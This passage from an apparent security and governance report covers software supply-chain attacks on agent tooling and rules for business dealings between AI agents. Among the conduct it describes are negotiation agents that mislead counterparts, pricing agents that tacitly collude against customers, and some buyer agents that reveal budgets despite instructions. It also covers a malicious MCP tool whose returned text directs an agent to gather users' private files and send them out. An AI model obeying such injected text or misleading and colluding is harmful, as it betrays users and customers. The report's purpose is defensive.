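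These settings can also bring the worm back, so removing an infected package without checking them may not get rid of it. ChainDrop added commands to a project's settings to restart itself when a developer opened the project in the VS Code editor or began a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Unit 42's sample, only the VS Code command worked, because the Claude Code command looked for a file that the worm had never put there. NHS England (2026) had already told health organisations in May to inspect the settings folders of both tools.

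Two attacks in the autumn targeted software made for agents. One was on MemOS, a MemTensor product that stores what an agent remembers between tasks. On 23 September attackers published infected versions on npm and PyPI within a few hours, after altering the project's pipelines to obtain its publishing tokens. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the npm version ran its hidden program whenever the agent started or looked something up in its memory. At each lookup, the program also received the text of the user's prompt. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the program, because it did not use one.

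The other target was Tensorlake, which provides cloud services and isolated environments for AI applications. On 7 October somebody added malicious files to its code under a maintainer's name, and the project's pipeline published them a day later. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), the malware collected settings and MCP files from Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed, as well as the usual passwords and tokens.

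Reports often call all of these worms, but only ChainDrop is known to have spread widely from its starting point.

| Case | Could it republish itself? | Did it spread to other packages? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | No | No |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, from 11 packages to 433 more |
| MemOS, September 2026 | Yes | None confirmed beyond MemTensor's two packages |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Yes | No infections from it reported |

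The evidence on MemOS is fairly good. Five days after the attack, Antipov (2026) reported in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that Aikido had searched public repositories for the files the worm was built to plant and found none. Private repositories could still contain some.

Victims of these worms also need to respond in the right order. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) warned that revoking a stolen token could set off a further attack, because part of ChainDrop checked whether the token still worked. Unit 42 found that component in its sample but nothing that would start it. Tensorlake's version had a similar monitor, probably meant to trigger something destructive. It is safer to shut down the infected machine and then immediately revoke its tokens from a clean one. Leaving the tokens active for days would be worse than the risk Marinho describes.

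### Signed releases that contain malicious code

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a software package was built, including the project, the version of the code and the pipeline run. A release like Cline 2.3.0 would lack a valid one, because the intruder published it without using the pipeline. Cline did not use attestations at the time, so its users could not have noticed that one was missing. Cline introduced them with the clean version, 2.4.0.

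Attestations are much less useful when the malicious code goes through the real pipeline. The attacker behind ChainDrop added files to the official copy of keyv's code and then made a release in the normal way, so the infected packages had valid and accurate attestations. In May, malware had taken over the short-lived credentials that the TanStack project's pipeline received for publishing. Kurmi (2026) reported that the resulting packages had valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a scheme that grades how well a build process resists tampering.

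Unit 42 also found that ChainDrop could obtain a valid signature for an infected release of one project, the JavaScript client for the search software OpenSearch. The researchers never saw this part run. They advise checking which pipeline an attestation names and what that pipeline was doing, because a valid signature shows only that the pipeline produced the package.

For most users, then, a missing or unexpected attestation is a good reason to reject a release, but a valid one is a weak reason to accept it. With important packages, a developer can follow the attestation back to the code and see who approved the latest changes. For keyv, that check would have led the developer to new files that somebody had added directly to the official code.

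### MCP servers and skills

Companies that keep careful lists of their packages often leave out the add-ons their agents use. An MCP server is a dependency whether it runs on a developer's laptop or on a vendor's computers. So is a skill, a downloadable folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts. After somebody has approved them, both can still change what an agent does.

OSV's *Malicious code in memtry-cli (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a package from July that installed an MCP server. One of the server's tools returned text that told the user's agent to search their folders for chat histories, CVs and financial documents. The agent was then supposed to submit what it found through the package's other tools. Much of the harm came from instructions in ordinary language, which a scanner that looks for malicious code can easily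 miss.

An attacker can also publish a harmless package first and release a malicious version later. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* (2026) describes a case involving a date library called easy-day-js. The library was clean on 16 June 2026. The next day the attacker released a malicious version and within minutes added it as a dependency to packages from Mastra, a framework for building agents. The attack affected 143 packages. The attacker used the account of a former contributor who still had publishing rights.

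The operator of a remote MCP server can change a tool without changing its name or address, whereas a changed package at least has a new version number. The manufacturer should therefore save the list of tools and their descriptions when it approves such a server. At each connection, its software can compare the current list with the saved one and block any changed tool until someone has reviewed it. Skills are easier to control, because the manufacturer can keep its own copies and let agents load only those. Neither measure would catch a tool like memtry's if its description stayed the same and only the text it returned became malicious, so the agent's access to files has to be narrow enough to limit the damage.

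The UK AI Security Institute found that most MCP servers showed signs of AI authorship by early 2026. This does not show that these servers are less safe, but a buyer can no longer assume that the publisher has read the code or can explain it when something goes wrong. The manufacturer can ask who maintains a server, how that person reviews changes and when they last fixed a reported flaw. If nobody answers, it should choose another server or write its own.

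### Controls for projects that publish software

The most important rule is that an agent that reads public input should have no access to secrets. It also should not be able to run commands, because a program it starts may reach the secrets another way, as Khan showed. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read the report and the code and suggest a label. Ordinary software can then apply the label if it is on a fixed list. Cline removed its agent and decided to limit any future automation of this kind to reading. An agent limited in this way cannot run the code to reproduce a bug, but a project that needs this can run the agent on a separate machine with no connection to its pipelines.

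Release pipelines also need their own build cache, or none. Khan recommends building releases without one, which adds a few minutes to each build. Cline has done this for every pipeline that handles publishing credentials. Nightly test versions should have their own package name and credential, so that a credential stolen from the nightly pipeline cannot be used to publish the regular version.

Short-lived publishing credentials would have prevented the events of 17 February. The registry recognises the project's pipeline and issues a credential for a single release, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget. Cline now publishes to npm only this way. The TanStack attack showed that malware already inside the pipeline can still use the credential while it is valid, and ChainDrop searched the memory of pipeline computers for such credentials. It is therefore best to split the pipeline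 into one job that installs the dependencies and builds the package but cannot publish, and another that publishes the finished file and installs nothing. A malicious dependency could still alter the package during the build, but it could not take the credential and use it on the project's other packages.

Older tokens remain a danger after a project switches to this method, so someone has to list and revoke them, along with the rights of people who have left. Doing so would have stopped the attack on Mastra. Cline's experience shows that the only reliable way to check that a token has been revoked is to try it and see that the registry refuses it.

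### Controls for organisations that install software

A firm should pin its dependencies by recording the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package, including the indirect ones. Its computers then install the same files each time, and a new release has no effect until somebody changes the record. During the MemOS attack, the infected versions were the newest when researchers found them, so a developer who installed the package without naming a version could get one. A pinned installation would have stayed on the clean version 0.1.20.

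Pinning matters more when agents install packages, because a coding agent that meets an error may fetch whichever package seems likely to fix it. k-reel (2026) describes malicious npm packages with lookalike names, three of which imitated Claude Code. If the agent can install only recorded packages, it has to propose any new one and wait for a person to add it. Pinned versions become outdated, so the firm also needs a routine for updating them.

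That routine should include a delay before accepting new releases. With a 24-hour delay, the manufacturer could not have installed Cline 2.3.0 before 3:26 a.m. on 18 February, 16 hours after the clean version came out. Its software would have skipped the bad release even if nobody at the firm had known about it. JFrog, which sells software that enforces such delays, says researchers flagged all the malicious packages in one Shai-Hulud wave within 24 hours. Tensorlake's infected version was also gone from npm by the time The Hacker News reported it on the day of its release.

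The delay works because security companies scan new packages, so it does not depend on other customers getting infected first. But it fails if nobody notices in time. The infected MemOS packages on npm were still available when The Hacker News reported the attack, hours after their release. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four packages with an already documented version of the worm had got past npm's malware scanning. The firm's software should therefore also check a list of known malicious packages after the 24 hours. The 24 hours have to run from each version's release, since the easy-day-js package was already a day old when it turned malicious.

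A delay also holds back security fixes. Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw is and start to use it against everyone who has not yet updated. Suppose the manufacturer installs 500 updates a year, of which five fix serious flaws in systems that face the internet. Delaying every update by a day leaves those systems exposed for five extra days a year. If the manufacturer allows exceptions for urgent fixes, somebody has to make five quick decisions a year, and the other 495 updates still arrive a day later.

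A named person, with a deputy, should decide whether to install a release early. Before approving it, they should confirm that the flaw it is meant to fix is real, using a source other than the package itself, such as a government advisory or a public vulnerability database. An attacker can label a malicious release "urgent security fix", and an agent might treat that label as true. While the decision is pending, the firm can sometimes switch off the affected feature or block outside access to it.

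New packages should first run in isolation, either on a temporary machine or in a container (a sealed-off part of a computer). This environment should hold no passwords and connect only to the registry. ChainDrop's program would have found nothing to steal there and no way to send data out. Coding agents should do all their work in the same kind of environment. Many developers find this inconvenient because an agent without credentials can't test code against the real database. They tend to add credentials one by one until the isolation gives little protection. A test database with invented records removes the main reason to add them.

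It also helps to turn off install scripts, although some packages need them to work.

| Control | Cline | ChainDrop | MemOS | Tensorlake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install scripts turned off | Stops it | Stops the main route | No effect | Stops it |
| 24-hour delay | Stops it | Probably stops it | Only with a check against known malicious packages | Stops it |
| Isolation during installation only | Keeps OpenClaw off the real machine | Prevents theft | No effect, since the program starts later | Prevents theft |
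| Isolation whenever the software runs | As above | As above | Limits theft to what is inside | As above |

### Reviewing contributions written by agents

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, and some of them now use agents. Most of these contributions are well meant, but during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a real project. Maintainers usually can't tell whether an agent wrote a change, so the rules have to work for all outside contributions, with a few additions for those declared as agent-written.

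1. A person submits each change, states whether an agent wrote it and answers questions about it. The project closes a contribution if its submitter can't explain it.
2. A maintainer reads the whole change before accepting it. An agent may comment on it, but its approval does not count.
3. Changes to install scripts, pipeline files, dependency lists or the settings of editors and agents need the approval of a second maintainer.
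4. The project tests outside contributions on machines without credentials, and it never reuses files from those tests in a release.
5. Each contribution has one purpose and is short enough to read in a single sitting. A new dependency needs a request of its own, with a reason.
6. Messages of support from other accounts do not speed up a decision, since one person or agent can run many accounts.

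The third rule covers the files where ChainDrop and Tensorlake's attacker hid their commands, which reviewers tend to skim. A review agent has the same weakness as Cline's agent because it reads text written by strangers, so it should only be able to post comments.

These rules take up maintainers' time, which is already short, and agents can produce contributions much faster than people can read them. A project can limit how many open contributions each newcomer may have. It can also ask newcomers to describe the problem first and submit code only if a maintainer wants it. These limits will delay some useful fixes and keep others from arriving at all.

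Maintainers need to follow the same rules. In the attacks on keyv and Tensorlake, the malicious code arrived through a maintainer's account or under a maintainer's name, so a review of only outsiders' changes would have missed it. GitHub can block any change to the official code until a second person approves it. Many small projects have only one maintainer. Their pipelines can instead send a notice to the maintainer's phone and wait a day before publishing, so the maintainer can cancel a release that somebody else started. A company that relies on such a project could pay one of its own developers to act as the second reviewer.

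## Agreeing rules with partners whose agents deal with one's own

Dealings between two firms' agents can go wrong even without an attack. Suppose the manufacturer signs a standing agreement with its main bearing supplier, and its purchasing agent orders directly from the supplier's sales agent. Both agents are genuine, neither has read a hidden instruction, and the order is within the spending limit. The bearings can still arrive a week late because the firms' systems use "deadline" for different dates. Each firm can inspect and change only its own systems, so neither can prevent such a mismatch alone.

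Reid and colleagues divide the remedy into two layers. Written terms bind the organisations and settle what words mean, which promises count and who pays when something goes wrong. Shared technical systems enforce some of those terms, for example by rejecting an order that has no delivery date. Software does this instantly, but it can only check what someone has made machine-readable. A person still has to apply the written terms to decide, for example, whether a flood excuses a late delivery.

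### Messages that the two sides read differently

Standards such as A2A mostly specify the format of a message. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a travel agent's software asking a booking agent to perform the task "book_flight" for New York. The message is correctly formatted, but the standard doesn't ensure that both agents agree on what the task requires or which of several airports "New York" means.

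According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), agents' messages seldom include sequence numbers, acknowledgements or time limits. If the supplier's agent doesn't answer an order for 600 bearings, the purchasing agent can't determine whether the message got lost, the supplier refused the order or the reply is still on its way. If it sends the order again, 1,200 bearings may arrive. A unique order number prevents this, because the supplier's software can recognise the second copy and return the first confirmation.

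A shared dictionary helps, but two agents can interpret the same definition differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing both agents the same events and comparing their responses. The manufacturer and the supplier could describe 20 situations, such as a lorry waiting at the gate or a pallet unloaded but not yet inspected, and ask each agent whether the goods count as delivered. If the answers differed too often, the firms would keep the term out of important messages until they had fixed the definition. They would repeat the test periodically, because an agent's interpretation can drift, for example when its model changes.

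Firms will probably undercount these failures. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so neither firm's log shows an error.

### Commitments that nobody meant to make

A human buyer can write "that sounds fine" without placing an order, and it should be equally clear whether an agent's reply commits its firm. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make this clear. In its example, a buyer wants 100 units for at most 1,000 in made-up money and will accept a part delivery of 80 or more. A supplier offers 90 units at 10 each, and a logistics firm offers a transport slot. Their agents can exchange any number of proposals, and even replying "accept" binds nobody. The order takes effect only when all three firms have confirmed the same version of the same text, which they identify by its hash, a short code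 computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character.

A road closure then threatens the delivery date, and the logistics agent proposes a later date. The current agreement stays in force until every firm whose rights would change has confirmed the new version. The new version must also set out what happens to each outstanding promise. The buyer's promise to pay after accepting the goods is the easiest to forget, because no payment is due yet. The software therefore takes the list of promises from the record of the current agreement instead of relying on the agent's proposal to include them all.

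On test cases designed to be difficult, this check led to the correct result 74% of the time, compared with 32% without it. The study's other comparisons were less clear. One favoured the alternative, and the researchers could not establish why.

Confirmation doesn't help if an agent confirms a bad deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the level of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6% and the most capable in none. The experiment deliberately left out the approval rules and cost checks that firms normally add, so the figures don't show how often firms lose money. They are still a strong reason to have ordinary software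 calculate the profit on each deal before a weak model can commit to it.

### Data that loses its conditions

Suppose a customer gives the manufacturer a confidential machine drawing, and its purchasing agent sends the drawing to the supplier to get the right bearing. The supplier's agent copies the measurements into a new file without the drawing's confidentiality notice and passes that file to a subcontractor. The manufacturer can't recall the new file and may not know it exists.

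A Google Cloud engineer in Grannis's article recommends that derived data inherit the access rules, retention period and audit trail of its source. This requires a label on each file stating who may receive it, for what purpose and until when, and each firm's software has to copy that label to anything an agent makes from the file. The shared system can block unlabelled files, but it can't control files that the supplier sends on by another route, so the written terms have to cover those.

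Sharing less in the first place is safer. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. The supplier in the example needed three measurements and a load rating, which the manufacturer could have sent without the drawing.

### Misleading statements in negotiations

Agents mislead each other in negotiations without being told to. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), copies of the same model bargained over everyday goods for up to six rounds, with both sides sending a price and a message in each round. In trials where only one side knew the other's limit, a second model rated how honest that side was about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully open). All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they rarely lied outright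 but often misled. For example, a rice seller that could go as low as $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

The better-informed side got the worse deal. Agents that knew the other side's limit settled too easily, while those that didn't know it opened with more extreme offers. The researchers also trained a small model purely for profit, and it got better prices but became less honest. In one version, the untrained buyer paid more than its own limit on average. A vendor that advertises a negotiating agent "optimised for savings" may have trained it in a similar way. The evidence is limited because the honesty scores came mainly from models and a person checked only 20 trials.

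An agent can also lose out by revealing too much. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested older models, many buyer agents revealed their budgets despite instructions not to. Even honest agents may divide the gains unevenly. When Liang and Xu paired top models from different providers, changing which provider's model acted as the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. The prompt's information about the cost of delay mattered more than any other factor they varied.

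Rules can forbid false statements of fact, such as claiming that an unfinished job is done or that a firm holds stock it doesn't have. They can't make both sides reveal their limits, and most firms wouldn't want them to. Some claims can also come with proof. The supplier in Wang and colleagues' example certifies that it can deliver at least 90 units without revealing its exact stock.

### Pricing agents that settle on high prices

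Competing sellers' agents can keep prices high without communicating. Each agent observes that rivals match its price cuts, which lowers everyone's profit, and often follow its price rises, so it stops cutting prices. Firms have little reason to look for this behaviour in their own agents, because they profit from it at their customers' expense.

The best evidence from a real market concerns older algorithms, not language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. According to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, adoption raised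 margins by about 15% overall. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted the software but did not rise where only some had. Stations in the fully automated areas also became quicker to match a rival's price cut. This pattern fits tacit collusion, though the researchers had no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company.

No comparable field data exist yet for language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that the models' use in pricing is too recent to have produced public data at scale. The evidence so far comes from simulations. One of the most detailed is in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026).

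Lee simulated a market with four sellers, each run by an agent using a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents couldn't communicate, but in every round they saw everyone's prices from up to 20 past rounds. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the last 50 rounds of each run. The table gives nine reference points and results, with profit scaled so that 0% is what the sellers would earn by competing and 100% is what they would earn by acting as a single monopoly.

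| Sellers' models | Average price | Profit on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: competition | 1.33 | 0% |
| Benchmark: monopoly | 2.05 | 100% |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, so a low profit score doesn't always mean low prices. Gemini opened with the highest price and kept prices high across the market, but in mixed markets its rivals undercut it slightly and earned more. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that had raised the price.

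The gap between Claude and Gemini on one side and DeepSeek and GPT on the other has strong statistical support. The effects of mixing models are less certain, because none remained significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. Lee also used the providers' cheapest models with reasoning at its lowest setting, so other versions may behave differently.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round from a full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An auditor who checks only the model and the prompt would miss this difference. Using a model only to write the pricing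 rules doesn't remove the risk of high prices. In most versions of the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), rules designed by the more advanced models led to higher prices than rules designed by people.

Telling agents not to collude seems to achieve little. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of sellers that could divide several products between them, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs, and a written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. When outside software monitored the market and imposed penalties from a published rulebook, the share fell to 5.6%. A marketplace could run such software. A buyer like the manufacturer can at least ask for sealed bids, so that suppliers' agents don't see the rival prices that Lee's agents relied on.

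### Many agents reacting at once

Agents that follow the same signal can disrupt a market without any of them making a mistake. Suppose the supplier cuts its price by 2% and 300 customers' purchasing agents respond within a minute by ordering three months' stock. The supplier's agent treats this as a surge in demand and raises the price by 10%, so all 300 switch to a competitor, whose agent then raises its price for the same reason. Human buyers would have noticed the cut at different times over several days.

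The best-known case, the Flash Crash of 2010, again involved older software. Reid and colleagues note that algorithmic trading contributed to the crash, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. They also cite GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

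A marketplace can slow these swings by briefly delaying transactions and pausing trade when too many agents switch at once. Two partners can do less, but they can cap the size of a single order and limit how often prices change. The manufacturer can also have its agent reorder at varying times.

### Terms for a standing agreement

The terms below cover the bearing agreement. The amounts and periods are examples for the two firms and their lawyers to adapt.

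1. *Definitions.* "Delivered" means unloaded at the named site and signed for. "Deadline" means the latest delivery time, in the site's local time. Each definition comes with examples that both agents have answered correctly.
2. *Messages.* Every message states its format version, order number, message number and expiry time. The shared system rejects messages with missing or unknown fields. The receiver acknowledges each one within a minute as received, refused or out of date, and "received" never means "agreed".
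3. *Confirmation.* An order binds the firms only when both ordering systems have signed the same version. A change needs a new version that deals with every outstanding promise.
4. *Approval.* A person at each firm approves any order that takes the day's total above $10,000, the first order for any new product and every change of bank details.
5. *Cancellation.* Either firm may cancel free of charge for two working hours after the second signature, and the supplier ships nothing before then. A person at each firm can agree to waive this for an urgent order.
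6. *Conduct.* Agents may keep costs and limits private but may not make false statements about stock, rival offers or completed work.
7. *Data.* Files carry labels stating their permitted recipients, purpose and deletion date, and anything derived from them carries the same labels.
8. *Incidents.* Each firm names a contact who answers at any hour and reports a suspected fault or leak within four hours. Either firm may pause all trading between the agents without penalty, while staff handle confirmed orders by phone. Both preserve their logs.
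9. *Disputes.* The signed record takes priority over the agents' conversation. Two named managers have five working days to settle a dispute, after which a named independent expert decides.

The daily total in the fourth term stops an agent from avoiding approval by splitting an order. Besides causing delay, the cancellation period could let a buyer's agent order from three suppliers and cancel two, leaving those two with stock they had set aside for nothing. The supplier may therefore want to limit free cancellations to, say, three a month.

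Here is a confirmation record for an order that the firms had to change. The supplier had promised 600 bearings but could deliver only 500 in time.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | 5208, version 2, replacing version 1 |
| Parties | The manufacturer as buyer, the supplier as seller |
| Goods and price | 500 sealed bearings at $14 each, $7,000 in total including delivery |
| Deadline | Delivered to the main plant by 16:00 on 15 January 2027 |
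| Acceptance | The manufacturer inspects within two working days of delivery |
| Payment | 30 days after acceptance, to the account in the supplier register |
| Promises in version 1 | Delivery of the other 100 bearings and payment of $1,400 for them both lapse without charge |
| Authority | Buyer's spending limit checked at 10:42:07; seller's stock reserved at 10:42:09 |
| Free cancellation | Two working hours from the second signature |
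| Hash of all the fields above | 9f3c…a1e7 |
| Signatures | Manufacturer's ordering system, 7 December 2026, 10:42:31; supplier's, 10:43:02 |

If the supplier's copy still listed 600, its hash would differ and the order would not take effect. Matching hashes show only that both firms signed the same words, so the record's meaning still depends on the definitions.

### Joining the two firms' logs

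Suppose the manufacturer cancels this order in time, but the bearings arrive anyway. The manufacturer's log shows a cancellation but the supplier's shows a customer query, so each firm has grounds to blame the other. The firms can find out what happened by joining the two logs.

| Time on 7 December | Manufacturer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| 12:31:10 | Sent message 88, cancelling order 5208 | |
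| 12:31:12 | | Received message 88 and sent a signed receipt |
| 12:31:13 | Stored the receipt | |
| 12:31:15 | | Sales agent filed message 88 as "query, no action" |
| 14:05:40 | | Warehouse released the order |

To build this table, an investigator collects every entry for order 5208 from both firms and matches them by message number. Each entry includes a hash of the message, so the investigator can check whether the firms sent and received the same text. The firms' clocks may disagree, but a message can't arrive before someone has sent it, so matched pairs help put the events in order. The investigator then looks for unmatched entries, such as a message that one firm sent and the other never recorded. Here every message matches, and the error is in how the sales agent classified the cancellation.

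Each firm signs its own entries with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that the entry came from the holder of that key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the entry is true. The supplier could validly sign a false statement that its warehouse released the goods at 12:20, before the cancellation. The signature would still have some value, because the supplier couldn't later deny having made the statement. To test whether the statement is true, the investigator needs evidence from someone else, such as the carrier's collection scan.

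A firm could also leave an embarrassing entry out of its log. This is harder if each entry includes the hash of the one before it, because removing an entry then breaks the chain. The firm could still rebuild the chain from that point, so the partners should send each other their latest hash every day. The signed receipt protects the manufacturer more directly, because it gives the manufacturer its own proof that the supplier received message 88.

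### Testing the agents together

A firm that tests only its own agent can get misleading results. In Lee's experiment, a seller that tested four copies of its DeepSeek agent would have seen profits 24% of the way from competition to monopoly. In a market with two Gemini agents, the figure was 73%. Price stability also depended on the other agents. Prices settled in at least 14 of 20 runs for every combination without GPT, but in no more than five for any combination with it.

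For a joint test, the manufacturer and the supplier connect their agents to a copy of the shared system with invented orders and no real money. They then deliberately send an order twice, delay a reply, lower the spending limit halfway through a purchase, plant an instruction in a quotation and make one delivery impossible. The test succeeds if it ends with the right order, or none, and the firms can see why from their combined logs. The firms should repeat the test whenever either changes its model, prompt or tools.

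Partners may be reluctant to test their agents together. A realistic test shows how an agent bargains and when it gives in, and the other side could use that in the next real negotiation. It could also practise against the agent until it found a weakness. Rival suppliers risk even more, and testing their pricing agents together could teach the firms how to keep prices high.

A neutral organisation can reduce these risks by running the test itself. Each firm keeps its model and prompt on its own computers, uses invented price limits and receives only its own results and a list of joint failures. The invented limits make the test less realistic, since an agent may behave differently with its real ones. If a partner still refuses, the manufacturer can build stand-ins for the supplier's agent from several models. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable because it depends on guesses about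 how the supplier's agent works. They describe shared test environments for agents from independent firms as an open problem, although several projects are developing them.

### An agreement among equals or a marketplace's rules

The manufacturer can negotiate terms with each partner or trade on a marketplace that sets them for everyone.

| | Agreement among equals | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The partners, by negotiation | The marketplace, and firms accept them or stay out |
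| Enforcement | Each firm's own systems, then the dispute process | The marketplace can reject messages, hold payments and suspend agents |
| Detecting collusion and sudden swings | Difficult, because each firm sees only its own trades | Possible, because the marketplace sees every trade on its platform |
| Adding a partner | New negotiations and often a new technical link | Little extra work if the partner has already joined |
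| Joint testing | By consent | The marketplace can make it a condition of entry |

Separate agreements become impractical as the number of firms grows. If ten firms all trade with each other, they need 45 two-party agreements, whereas each firm would have to join a marketplace only once. The ten firms can also sign one joint agreement, but then all of them have to approve each change. Different vendors' agent software may also implement the same standard differently, which adds to the work.

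However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, as long as sales hold up, so it has less reason to look for collusion. It may also keep the joined logs to itself. Before connecting an agent, the manufacturer should check whether it can get those logs in a dispute, how long it has to cancel an order, and whether anyone outside the marketplace reviews its monitoring.

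It makes sense for the manufacturer to negotiate an agreement with the bearing supplier, because the two firms trade every week and a late delivery can stop production. For occasional purchases of standard goods, a marketplace's rules are usually enough. If those rules don't allow cancellation, the manufacturer can give its agent a lower spending limit there and have a person approve more of the orders.

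## Admitting, restricting or refusing strangers' agents

The manufacturer also sells spare parts to the public through a web shop. The firm hasn't examined the agents that visit the shop and has no agreement covering them. It may not know who operates an agent or whether the customer whose account the agent uses sent it. Banks and public services have the same problem. A public service usually can't turn away the person behind the agent, so if it refuses agents, it has to offer that person another way to apply.

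### Agents that look like customers

An online shop built for people may have been serving agents for months without noticing. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional shopping assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. The shop receives requests from the customer's usual computer, under the customer's own login.

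Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Amazon alleges that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Even an accurate string is weak evidence of a program's identity, because any program can send the same text.

A shop can try to detect agents by looking for odd behaviour, such as a visitor who opens 40 product pages in a minute. But this misses agents that work at a human pace, and a test of how fast someone fills in a form will flag people who use password managers. Agents are even harder to detect at the help desk, since they can write chat messages that read like a customer's. The shop should therefore assume that agents can reach any page its customers can.

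### Four policies and three tasks

The shop can refuse agents, admit them to public pages only, give them an interface that accepts only a few fixed requests, or admit agents that a shared scheme vouches for. The best choice depends on the task. The third task below is changing the bank account where the shop sends a trade customer's refunds.

| Policy | Product search | Refund | Change of bank details |
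|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse agents | Loses sales to shops that admit them | Customer has to apply without an agent | Undeclared agents may still get through |
| Public pages only | Works, with a cap on pages per minute | Agent can read the returns policy | Not available to declared agents |
| Narrow interface | Gives current price and stock | Takes an order number and a reason | Agent can only ask the shop to contact the customer |
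| Vouched-for agents | Adds little | Allows higher limits, since the shop can trace the operator | Still needs the customer's own confirmation |

The shop can let any agent search its products, because the main risk is extra load. For refunds, a narrow interface works well if the money always goes back to the original card, because someone who has stolen a customer's login then gains nothing. But an agent can file 300 plausible false complaints about broken parts with little more effort than one, so the shop should cap the refunds it pays before inspecting the returned goods.

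Changing bank details is the most dangerous task because every later payment goes to the new account. An undeclared agent with the customer's password looks like the customer, so a rule that applies only to agents won't stop it. The shop should ask every visitor to confirm the change on a phone registered earlier. In case the agent also controls that phone, the shop should notify the old contact address and wait two days before paying into the new account.

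### Signed web requests

An agent's operator can identify itself more reliably by signing the agent's requests. In a method called Web Bot Auth, the operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its web domain. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the site's address and an expiry time. The site, or the company that filters its traffic, fetches the published key and checks the signature. Someone who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after it expires.

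A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the domain's key. The shop can then set a page limit for that operator or block it after abuse. The signature doesn't show that a customer sent the agent, and a fraudster can register a domain and sign requests correctly. The method also can't detect agents that don't sign.

Signing requests is easiest for agents that run in their operator's data centre. Perplexity's Comet browser sends its requests from customers' computers. If Perplexity stored the same secret key on all of them, a user could copy the key into other software, so Perplexity would have to sign each request on its own servers or give each browser a separate key.

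### Paying through an agent

Signed requests don't show whether the customer agreed to pay. The payment industry has developed several schemes for this.

In Mastercard Agent Pay, Mastercard registers the agent and the cardholder authorises it. The agent then receives a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within the cardholder's limits, so it never holds the real number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts earlier, when the agent arrives at the shop. Agents that Visa has approved sign their web requests and state whether they are browsing or paying, and the shop checks the signatures against keys that Visa lists. The shop relies on Visa's vetting instead of judging an unfamiliar domain itself.

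Google's Agent Payments Protocol is not tied to one card network. In its September 2025 version, three signed records called mandates accompany a purchase. The intent mandate sets out what the customer wants and on what conditions, the cart mandate lists the exact goods and price, and the payment mandate shows the bank and the payment network that an agent took part.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to buy a P40 pump seal for at most $60, and the shop accepts signed requests, mandates and card tokens.

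1. The customer approves the task on their phone, which signs an intent mandate for one P40 seal, up to $60, valid today.
2. The assistant sends a signed request to the shop, which recognises the operator and offers part 7731 for $54 including delivery.
3. The shop signs a cart with those details, and the customer approves it on the phone. If the customer has allowed unattended purchases, the intent mandate takes the place of this approval.
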